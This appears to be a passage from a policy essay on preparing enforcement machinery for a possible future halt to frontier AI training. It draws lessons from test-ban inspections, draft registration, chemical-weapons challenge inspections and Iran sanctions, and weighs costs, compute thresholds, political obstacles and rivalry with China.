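An AI register could also have everyday users, such as investigators tracing smuggled chips and grid operators planning for new demand. But it would have fewer users to defend its budget than seismic monitoring does, because seismic data can be shared with any university, while the location and workload of an AI cluster may be a trade or military secret.

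On-site inspection is the part of the test-ban system that most resembles a halt, but it has been practised less. Until the treaty enters into force, inspectors can't use it to visit a suspected test site, so they train in exercises. The organisation scheduled its next full field exercise for Namibia in 2026, the first since 2014. Twelve years would be far too long between rehearsals of an AI halt, because the chips, buildings and training methods would all have changed.

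### A draft register with missing names

The United States last drafted anyone in 1973, but it still requires most men aged 18 to 25 to register. The Selective Service System's *Annual Report to Congress* (2026) records no inductions in 2025. The list has recently cost around $30 million a year, or about $2 for each of its roughly 15 million names. The register in the AI estimate would cost about $5 a year for each H100-equivalent at the 100 sites.

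The draft register has become less complete even though the duty to register has not changed. IBTimes UK's *US Military Draft Registration Becomes Automatic in December* puts the registration rate at 81 percent in 2024, down from 84 percent in 2023. The number of registered men fell from 15.6 million in 2022 to 15.2 million in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service.

A change to student aid caused much of that fall. Men used to have to register to receive federal aid, and could do so on the aid application form. Congress removed both the requirement and the option when it simplified the form. About a fifth of each year's registrations had come through the form, according to Sandboxx's *Military draft registration is going down, so Congress wants to take action*. A chip register that took its data from export licences could lose data in the same way if a later government relaxed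 export controls without considering the effect on a halt.

Registration is also lower among the youngest men than the national rate suggests. Responsible Statecraft quotes the agency as saying that only 39.9 percent of 18-year-olds were registered, compared with 61.8 percent in 2020. Most men register eventually, but often years after the age when they would be most likely to be drafted. Late entries would be just as damaging in an AI register, because the newest clusters are usually the fastest.

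Congress tried to solve the problem by making registration automatic. A law signed in December 2025 requires the agency to find and register men using data from other federal agencies, starting on 19 December 2026. The agency expected to spend about $6 million on the system, according to ABC News' *What to know about the automatic system to register young men* (2026). Forty-six states and territories already registered men automatically in some form, for instance when they got a driving licence.

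The Selective Service sent its proposed rules for automatic draft registration to the White House in March 2026 and withdrew them on 23 July. Hasbrouck, who campaigns against the draft, suspects that the White House wanted to avoid drawing attention to it during an unpopular war with Iran (*Selective Service Withdraws Proposed Rules for ‘Automatic’ Draft Registration*, 2026). Neither the White House nor the agency had explained the withdrawal when he wrote. On 27 November, three weeks before the deadline, the agency had still not published any details of the system, according to *Automatic Registration for a Military Draft* (2026), a flyer from opponents of the draft.

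If Hasbrouck is right about the reason, a dormant AI halt could have the same problem. The register most needs improvement when a halt seems most likely, but any work on it then looks like preparation for an actual halt. Automating the register is safer while nobody is paying attention to it.

Selective Service does at least rehearse. Its *FY 2025 Annual Performance Report and FY 2026-2027 Annual Performance Plan* (2026) reports 24 training sessions in 2025 and more than 750 people certified as fully qualified. That is several times its permanent staff, because the agency also relies on people such as military reservists. A small permanent staff with a trained reserve would also suit an AI inspectorate. But Selective Service did not finish its list of essential tasks that year, because it could not validate the list without a full cycle of exercises.

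### Inspections nobody has requested

Since the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997, any member state has been able to demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state, but none ever has. The accused state cannot refuse. It gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country, and then has up to 36 hours to bring them to the edge of the site.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) still has to be ready, and its member states asked its secretariat in 2003 and again in 2008 to report any problem in maintaining that readiness. The organisation was still reporting on the subject in July 2025 (OPCW, 2025). Its inspectors maintain their skills through exercises and other work, and in October it told member states that it had strengthened its capacity for unplanned operations (OPCW, 2025).

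Exercises can't make a government willing to request a challenge inspection. A request is a public accusation, and a state that accuses another looks foolish if inspectors find nothing, and may be accused in return. After almost 30 years without a request, the first would itself be a diplomatic event. The secretariat can't get around this reluctance because it has no right to start an investigation itself.

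An AI halt should therefore not depend on one state accusing another. If inspectors already visit every large site on a schedule, a visit after the trigger is just one more routine visit. The convention's timetable would also be too slow for the largest sites. Notice and travel could take 48 hours, during which a cluster of a million H100s could perform about 7 × 10^25 operations.

### Sanctions that returned without their monitors

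The United Nations sanctions on Iran are the closest example of a dormant obligation being activated. When the Security Council endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal, it agreed to lift its sanctions but kept a way to restore them. If a participant complained that Iran had seriously broken the deal, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany complained on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later.

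The legal duty returned on time, but without the people who used to monitor it. When the deal took effect in January 2016, the Council had dissolved its Iran sanctions committee and a panel of up to eight experts who investigated violations. Restoring them required states to agree on appointments. Russia and China argued that the sanctions had not lawfully returned, and at the end of 2025 there was still no working panel.

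Some enforcement resumed because states didn't have to wait for the panel. The European Union restored its own sanctions within days, using officials and banks that already enforced many other sanctions. An AI treaty would be more likely to work immediately if each state kept its own inspectors and the international body only coordinated them.

It is hard to judge from later events how much the missing panel mattered, because by April 2026 the United States was at war with Iran, as ABC News mentioned in its article on the draft, and a war affects shipments and inspections far more than eight experts could. But the delay in the first three months is enough to be a warning for a halt that has to work within days. A treaty could avoid the same delay by appointing the monitors when it is signed, keeping them in their posts until the halt is triggered, and letting them deploy without a new vote.

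### How people and drills wear out

An inspectorate decays even if its budget is secure. If 10 percent of its 300 inspectors leave each year, it has to hire 30 a year to stay the same size. If training takes a year, only about 270 are ready at any time. AI companies may draw more people away by offering the best technicians much higher salaries. If 20 percent leave each year, the number ready falls to about 240.

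A hiring freeze does far more damage. After three years without hiring, 219 inspectors would remain at 10 percent annual attrition, and 154 at 20 percent. A freeze is a tempting way to save money while the inspectors' duty is dormant, because nobody notices the missing people until the halt is triggered. Rebuilding the staff would then take at least a year, however much money the government offered.

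Staff turnover erodes experience even when headcount holds steady. If everyone takes part in a single full drill and 10 percent of the staff are replaced each year, only 28 percent of the staff 12 years later will have been through one. At 20 percent turnover, the share is 7 percent. A yearly drill keeps it at 80 percent or more even at the higher rate. Drills also expose small failures that a budget audit would miss, such as a duty officer's number that no longer works or a disconnected meter.

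Records need regular testing too. An inspector can test a register by choosing 50 entries at random each month and checking the owner, chip count and emergency contact. If a tenth of the register's entries are wrong, the sample has an over 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. These checks would cost far less than a complete recount, and officials would learn early whether owners had stopped reporting changes.

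### Thresholds that age

The compute threshold can become useless even if every inspector stays and every record is correct, because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling. If that requirement falls by a factor of f each year, it will have fallen by a factor of f^t after t years of dormancy.

Barnett cites estimates of f from 3 to 60. Over three years, the low estimate divides the compute a model takes by 27, and the high one divides it by 216,000. The table applies both rates, and a middle one for comparison, to a model that takes 10^26 operations today.

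| Yearly fall | Compute needed after three years | H100s needed to train it in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 97,000 |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 3,600 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 97 |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP | Fewer than one |

At the low rate, the machinery would still work if officials lowered the threshold and extended the register to clusters of a few thousand chips. At the high rate, a single H100 could train the model in about two weeks. Barnett says compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if one consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Three years at the high rate would come close to that point, and no realistic number of inspectors could compensate for the change.

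The estimates differ so much partly because they measure different things. The 3-fold figure is close to the result of a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which measured how accurately language models predicted text over about a decade. The 60-fold figure comes from a 2025 estimate by Aaron Scher of "catch-up" progress, meaning how quickly it becomes cheaper to match a capability someone else has reached. A follower knows the goal is achievable and can often train on a stronger model's answers, so its costs should fall faster than the leader's.

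The range widens further because researchers disagree about how much of a gain in test scores to count as algorithmic progress. The gain may come from better training data or from practice on similar questions. Some improvements also help large models more than small ones, so a rate measured at one scale may be wrong at another. The 60-fold rate is not a safe basis for a three-year forecast, since it describes a recent period and some of the savings may be possible only once.

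The leader's rate affects when the first dangerous model appears, and the catch-up rate then determines how soon others can build their own. Officials may therefore have to lower the threshold fastest just after the halt is triggered. Locking away the dangerous model and restricting research should slow others down, but they can't erase methods that developers have already published.

If the right threshold changes by a factor of f each year and the law tolerates an error of a factor of k, officials must review the threshold at least every ln k / ln f years. To keep the error within threefold, they would have to review it every year at the 3-fold rate, about every six months at the 10-fold rate, and about every three months at the 60-fold rate.

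At each review, officials would need to find the smallest training run that had reached a chosen set of dangerous capabilities and compare it with the smallest from the previous review. They can't do this if developers report only runs above the threshold, because evidence that dangerous capabilities now take less compute would come from models below it. Requiring developers to report the compute and test results of models down to a hundredth of the threshold would give officials much more of the data they need. Officials could also train small models themselves to check whether a published method saves as much compute as its inventors say.

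The law could make the threshold fall automatically by two-thirds each year unless the reviewers chose another figure. The threshold would then keep falling even if the agency missed its deadlines, as Selective Service may be about to do. The reviews would still be needed, because if the true rate were 60-fold a year, an automatic 3-fold cut would leave the threshold 8,000 times too high after three years.

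Lowering the threshold also raises the yearly cost. If 1,000 smaller sites were added and each needed a monthly visit of five inspector-days, the state would need 600 more inspectors, assuming each spent 100 days a year on site. They would cost $180 million, and equipment at $150,000 per site would add $150 million, bringing the total to about $1.3 billion a year. With 10,000 extra sites, the total would be over $4 billion a year, and the state would have to find and train 6,000 more inspectors.

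## Political obstacles to building for a halt that may never come

Even the cheapest version of the machinery needs a legislature to keep funding it. Companies and agencies can see in advance what they would have to pay, while the benefit goes to the public, and only if the trigger is met.

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each year that the trigger is met. A president would then have a 19 percent chance of needing the machinery during a four-year term, and a member of the House would have about a 10 percent chance during a two-year term. About four in five presidents would spend money on machinery that went unused while they were in office. At 20 percent a year, the president's chance rises to 59 percent. People who expect danger soon will therefore find the spending much easier to justify than people who don't, although a duty that stays dormant until the trigger is met is supposed to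 suit both.

Investors may object too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* estimates that roughly 40 percent of the stock market depends on expectations about AI, and that a third of American wealth is in those shares. Politicians could reasonably fear that preparing for a halt would make share prices fall. There is a little evidence against this. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and would delay the next model's pretraining by at least six weeks. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading. But that was only one morning's trading, and these delays are far milder than a halt.

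### Who has asked for the machinery

Much of the demand in 2026 came from the companies that a halt would stop. On 4 June the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research arm, called for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic offered to help build systems for checking that developers in other countries had stopped. It expected to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same. It also said that a credible pause needs rules for what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides.

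Anthropic warned that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. That is fair for the computation on the chips but doubtful for the buildings that house them, since the largest are visible from space.

On 28 July, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development, without asking anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counts 1,224 signatories and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. He also quotes Andrew Trask's estimate that 9.8 percent of staff had signed at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google, including DeepMind. Those are small minorities, but they include Anthropic's chief executive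 and OpenAI's chief scientist. One signatory, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, accepted that the capacity to slow development might never be needed but still thought it urgent to start building it.

Pressure increased in September, when the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on frontier companies in a letter to agree on a shared framework for pacing development (New York State Assembly, 2026). Later that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed independent evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably.

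On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed using Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Disclosure and independent checks could supply some of the reports and inspectors that a halt needs, but Burnham has not proposed a duty to halt. He has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, so Britain may build little enforcement machinery of its own in the meantime.

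Most of these people do not want a halt. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the July signatories, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The machinery therefore has more supporters than the dormant halt. The machinery's supporters can probably agree to pay for a register, but their alliance could break up once someone has to specify when the chips must be shut off.

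### The White House and the Senate

ABC News reports that the Trump administration has favoured light regulation to keep American companies ahead of China. The administration has still intervened when particular models worried it, such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and it negotiated the voluntary White House Accord. Officials seem willing to stop a model at their own discretion but reluctant to accept standing rules about when they must, and a dormant halt obligation is a set of such rules.

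Congress has not supplied them either. In mid-September, senators from both parties were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The senators disagreed about how far the bill should go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, said any committee action would have to wait for the session after the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

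On the same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a separate bill on mandatory safety reviews, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. He used a shortcut called unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Cruz objected. Warner promised to keep pushing for the bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks it*). The objection shows that a safety bill could not pass unopposed even two months after the attack on Hugging Face, but it is little evidence of how many senators would have voted for the bill.

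Sponsors of unpassed bills will have to start again in the next Congress. Democrats had been preparing AI proposals in case they controlled a chamber, as IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* describes, but one chamber isn't enough. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators, and President Trump can veto whatever passes, so a law probably needs support from both parties. There is some bipartisan support for AI legislation. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their AI bill in September (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

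A compromise could leave officials less prepared for a halt than they are now. The September draft would have overridden state laws while letting the government block models, a power that matters mainly at release. If a federal law cancelled the reporting duties in California, New York and Illinois without replacing them, the government could stop a company from selling a model but would know less about models still in training.

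### Other uses for the same powers

Opponents of a standing enforcement apparatus expect governments to use it for purposes other than a halt. An official who can disconnect a data centre could threaten a company because its chatbot criticised the president. Mowshowitz notes that some critics of the July statement saw "international tyranny" in any groundwork for an agreement. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports a more domestic complaint from Sacks, an investor who became Trump's AI adviser in 2025. He accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences.

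Amodei replied that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to think all regulation slows technology down. Airlines are the usual counterexample, since they are heavily regulated and commercially successful. But Sacks's worry about bureaucracy is partly justified here, because inspectors whose main duty is dormant have more time to look for other tasks than aviation inspectors, who have aircraft to check every day.

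Governments without precise powers stretch vague ones, as the Commerce Department probably did in June when it suspended two of Anthropic's models. A halt statute could require a published finding, make each order expire after 30 days unless a court or legislature renewed it, and forbid officials to use inspection data for anything else. Congress already restricts one dormant power in a similar way, by barring the draft agency from spending its budget on inducting anyone.

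These limits would restrain a government that obeys courts, but one that doesn't could misuse the list of every large cluster. A state can reduce that danger by having one agency keep the register, another give the order and a third employ the inspectors. But each division adds a handover on the day of activation, when a delay of even a few hours matters.

### Trade and military secrets

A complete register would also be valuable to spies. It would show which companies were buying the newest chips, how each cluster was networked and where its power came in. A hostile state could use the register to choose targets for sabotage.

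Much of this information is already public for the largest sites, because Epoch AI publishes their locations and estimated capacity. Power meters also reveal little about a model, so a state that wanted only a blunt halt could collect far less sensitive information than one that wanted a selective halt.

Two kinds of record are harder to justify. A record of where model weights are saved would help a thief find them, and the existence of military clusters may itself be secret. To protect the weights, a state could have each developer keep an encrypted list that opens only with two keys, one held by the developer and one by a court, and then test the procedure in drills. There is no equally good solution for military sites. If a treaty exempts them, a government could move a prohibited run into one, and if it includes them, the armed forces will lobby against it. Negotiators might settle for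 metering and limiting the power a military site draws, which would cap the amount of computing it could do but leave some doubt about what the chips were being used for.

### Who controls the compute

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects that Amodei's plan would let a few powerful companies in one country agree on standards and on how fast the technology should advance. Amodei has said that some coordination between companies would need government support because of legal obstacles. Gomez rejects letting companies write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

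Others distrust Anthropic in particular. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is calling for a slower race while winning it. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) questions the timing of the June report, which came days after Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing. Jeremy Howard, who himself opposes a slowdown, argued that a leading laboratory sincere about wanting one would stop using its best model for its own frontier research but let everyone else use it (quoted in Willison 2026). He thought Anthropic was doing the reverse, which would widen its advantage.

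A state may need a register even if some of its supporters have selfish motives. Gomez also has a commercial interest, since Cohere competes with the companies he criticises. But his objection is relevant to who should run the enforcement machinery. Leading companies could set a compute threshold that they have already passed and their rivals will soon reach. If a public body set the threshold instead and applied it to every company, including those already ahead, the register could constrain the most powerful companies. It would also give outsiders better evidence of how concentrated compute already is.

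Public control would not fully satisfy Gomez, because an agreement run by the United States and China would still leave Canada with little say over a halt that stopped Canadian companies. Smaller countries could get seats on the body that reviews thresholds and places for their own inspectors on the inspection teams. They could not realistically each get a veto, because any one country could then block a halt.

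### A promise that reassures people too much

A halt law that has not yet been triggered may persuade people that the danger is under control even if nobody could enforce a halt. Voters would hear a promise that dangerous training will stop, and legislators could cut the inspectors' budget without appearing to change that promise.

Companies' own pledges suggest this worry is justified. Quartz cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic had walked back an internal pledge to halt development if conditions became dangerous. Anthropic attributed the change to a political climate that had come to favour national competitiveness over precaution. The pledge weakened as competition grew, which is when it was most likely to matter.

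OpenAI had promised to pause development if a model reached the "critical" risk level in its safety policy. Several outside experts thought the Hugging Face attack might have crossed that line, Nolan reports, but by late July OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. According to Axios, Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause its own training, but outsiders could not tell whether this was the promised pause, how much training it covered, or what would end it.

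A statute is harder to abandon than a company policy, and legislators can write it so that neglect is visible. They could require a yearly readiness report showing how long each large site took to shut down a section in a drill, how many inspectors could travel within a day, and what share of sampled register entries was correct. The law could also suspend new licences if readiness fell below a set standard. Companies would then have a reason to lobby for the inspectors' budget, but also for a lower standard.

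Nate Soares of MIRI raises a deeper version of this worry about the July statement. He thinks phrases such as "security measures" and "strengthen oversight" make the problem look manageable by ordinary means, and he doubts that it will be once AI systems start rapidly improving themselves. Readiness reports cannot resolve this concern because, if he is right, a halt triggered after rapid self-improvement begins comes too late however well the inspectors perform. The trigger would have to be much more cautious.

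### Falling behind a rival

Many American officials see China as the main reason not to act. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, thinks China is unlikely to cooperate and has shown interest in safeguards mostly to reduce the American lead. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Associated Press (via ABC News) that the coordination a slowdown requires is "highly unrealistic" in today's world.

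Sen. Mark Warner has argued that the United States can strengthen AI safety without losing the race to China (PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety without losing race to China* (2026)). He is probably right about the enforcement machinery alone, because registering chips and training inspectors doesn't slow anyone's research, and the yearly cost is small for the industry. A country would be at a serious disadvantage only if it halted and its rival didn't.

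A treaty can make the halt binding only when both sides have admitted each other's inspectors, but either side could then prevent a halt by refusing entry. A state might reasonably accept an unconditional stop of a few days, followed by a longer one that lasts only while its rival complies. The nearest Chinese company is perhaps six months behind, so the United States would lose little of its lead by stopping for a few days.

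Axios describes AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing even when it knows the other has stopped, so inspections alone won't stop the race and penalties are needed. Anthropic describes its own position differently, saying it expects to stop if others verifiably do. If its rivals feel the same way, the main problem is a lack of trust, which inspections could mostly solve. Nobody can be sure which companies or governments would keep their word, so a halt needs both inspections and penalties.

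Chinese leaders have another reason for doubt, which is that a halt would preserve the leading country's advantage. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China while "holding the line on export controls", and Anthropic has argued separately that democracies must lead in AI. To Chinese leaders, this looks like an invitation to stop while they are behind and have fewer chips. Offering China more chips in return for inspections would make the bargain fairer but would give up the advantage that Amodei wants to protect.

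Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to establish an incident-reporting hotline with China. A hotline would let one government warn the other about a runaway model within minutes, which could help officials decide whether to declare a trigger met, but it would not let either side count the other's chips.

### Giving the machinery a daily job

Supporters want the machinery to have other uses, so that the money is not wasted if a halt never comes. Barnett argues that steering, slowing and halting AI need largely the same infrastructure. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* similarly tries to appeal to people who disagree about the danger. It recommends faster work on verification technology and diplomacy that keeps cooperation possible, alongside measures to extend the American lead over China.

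How far this works depends on the job. The parts that see regular use would be kept in order, and the others could still decay:

| Daily use | Parts it would maintain | What a halt would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Export control | Chip sales records, customers' identities, checks abroad | Inspectors and halt powers at home |
| Security against theft and sabotage | Records of where weights are, site guards, duty officers | Proof that training has stopped |
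| Energy planning | Addresses, separate meters, plans for shedding load | Chip counts and the names of users |
| A legal wait before AI improves the next AI | Compute accounts, notices of training runs, outside evaluators | A way to find undeclared clusters |

The last use comes closest to a halt. According to Parekh, Amodei proposes a legally required waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Regulators would have to know which models were helping to train which others, and an office that checked this every few months would be practising much of what a selective halt requires. The other three uses are politically easier but give the government little power over a training run in Texas or Tennessee.

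Two American rules that ended in 2025 are the best evidence on whether routine use protects such systems. In January, President Trump revoked the executive order behind BIS's proposed reporting rule for developers and cluster owners. In May, his administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule. Both rules would have been used every month, but neither survived the change of president.

The reporting rule and the Diffusion Rule failed in different ways. The reporting rule would have imposed very little burden, so that can hardly explain its end. It was vulnerable because a new president could cancel the order behind it with a signature. The Diffusion Rule's routine function, rationing chips by country, turned American exporters and dozens of foreign governments against it. A dormant version might have attracted less attention, so regular use probably did make the Diffusion Rule a target.

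But neither rule had taken effect, so no one relied on it yet. The network for detecting nuclear tests has lasted longer partly because countries also use it for tsunami warnings. Chip export controls themselves survived the change of administration, and in November 2026 BIS extended them to chips rented by Chinese companies. Politicians of both parties want to keep advanced chips from China, but far fewer wanted to ration them to India or Brazil. Everyday use seems to protect enforcement machinery when that use has bipartisan support and a basis in statute, but to make the machinery more vulnerable when the use itself is contested.

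Export control is therefore the politically safest use of a chip register in Washington, but it could be the worst one for an international halt. If the inspectors who count chips in China also look for smuggled ones, every honest inspection could lead to new American restrictions, and Beijing would have good reason to keep the inspectors out. A state could separate export enforcement from treaty inspection by letting its export officials use domestic sales records while barring them from using what treaty inspectors find abroad. American politicians would then have to accept that some smuggled chips would stay in place even after inspectors had found them, because the inspectors had promised not to share their findings with export officials.
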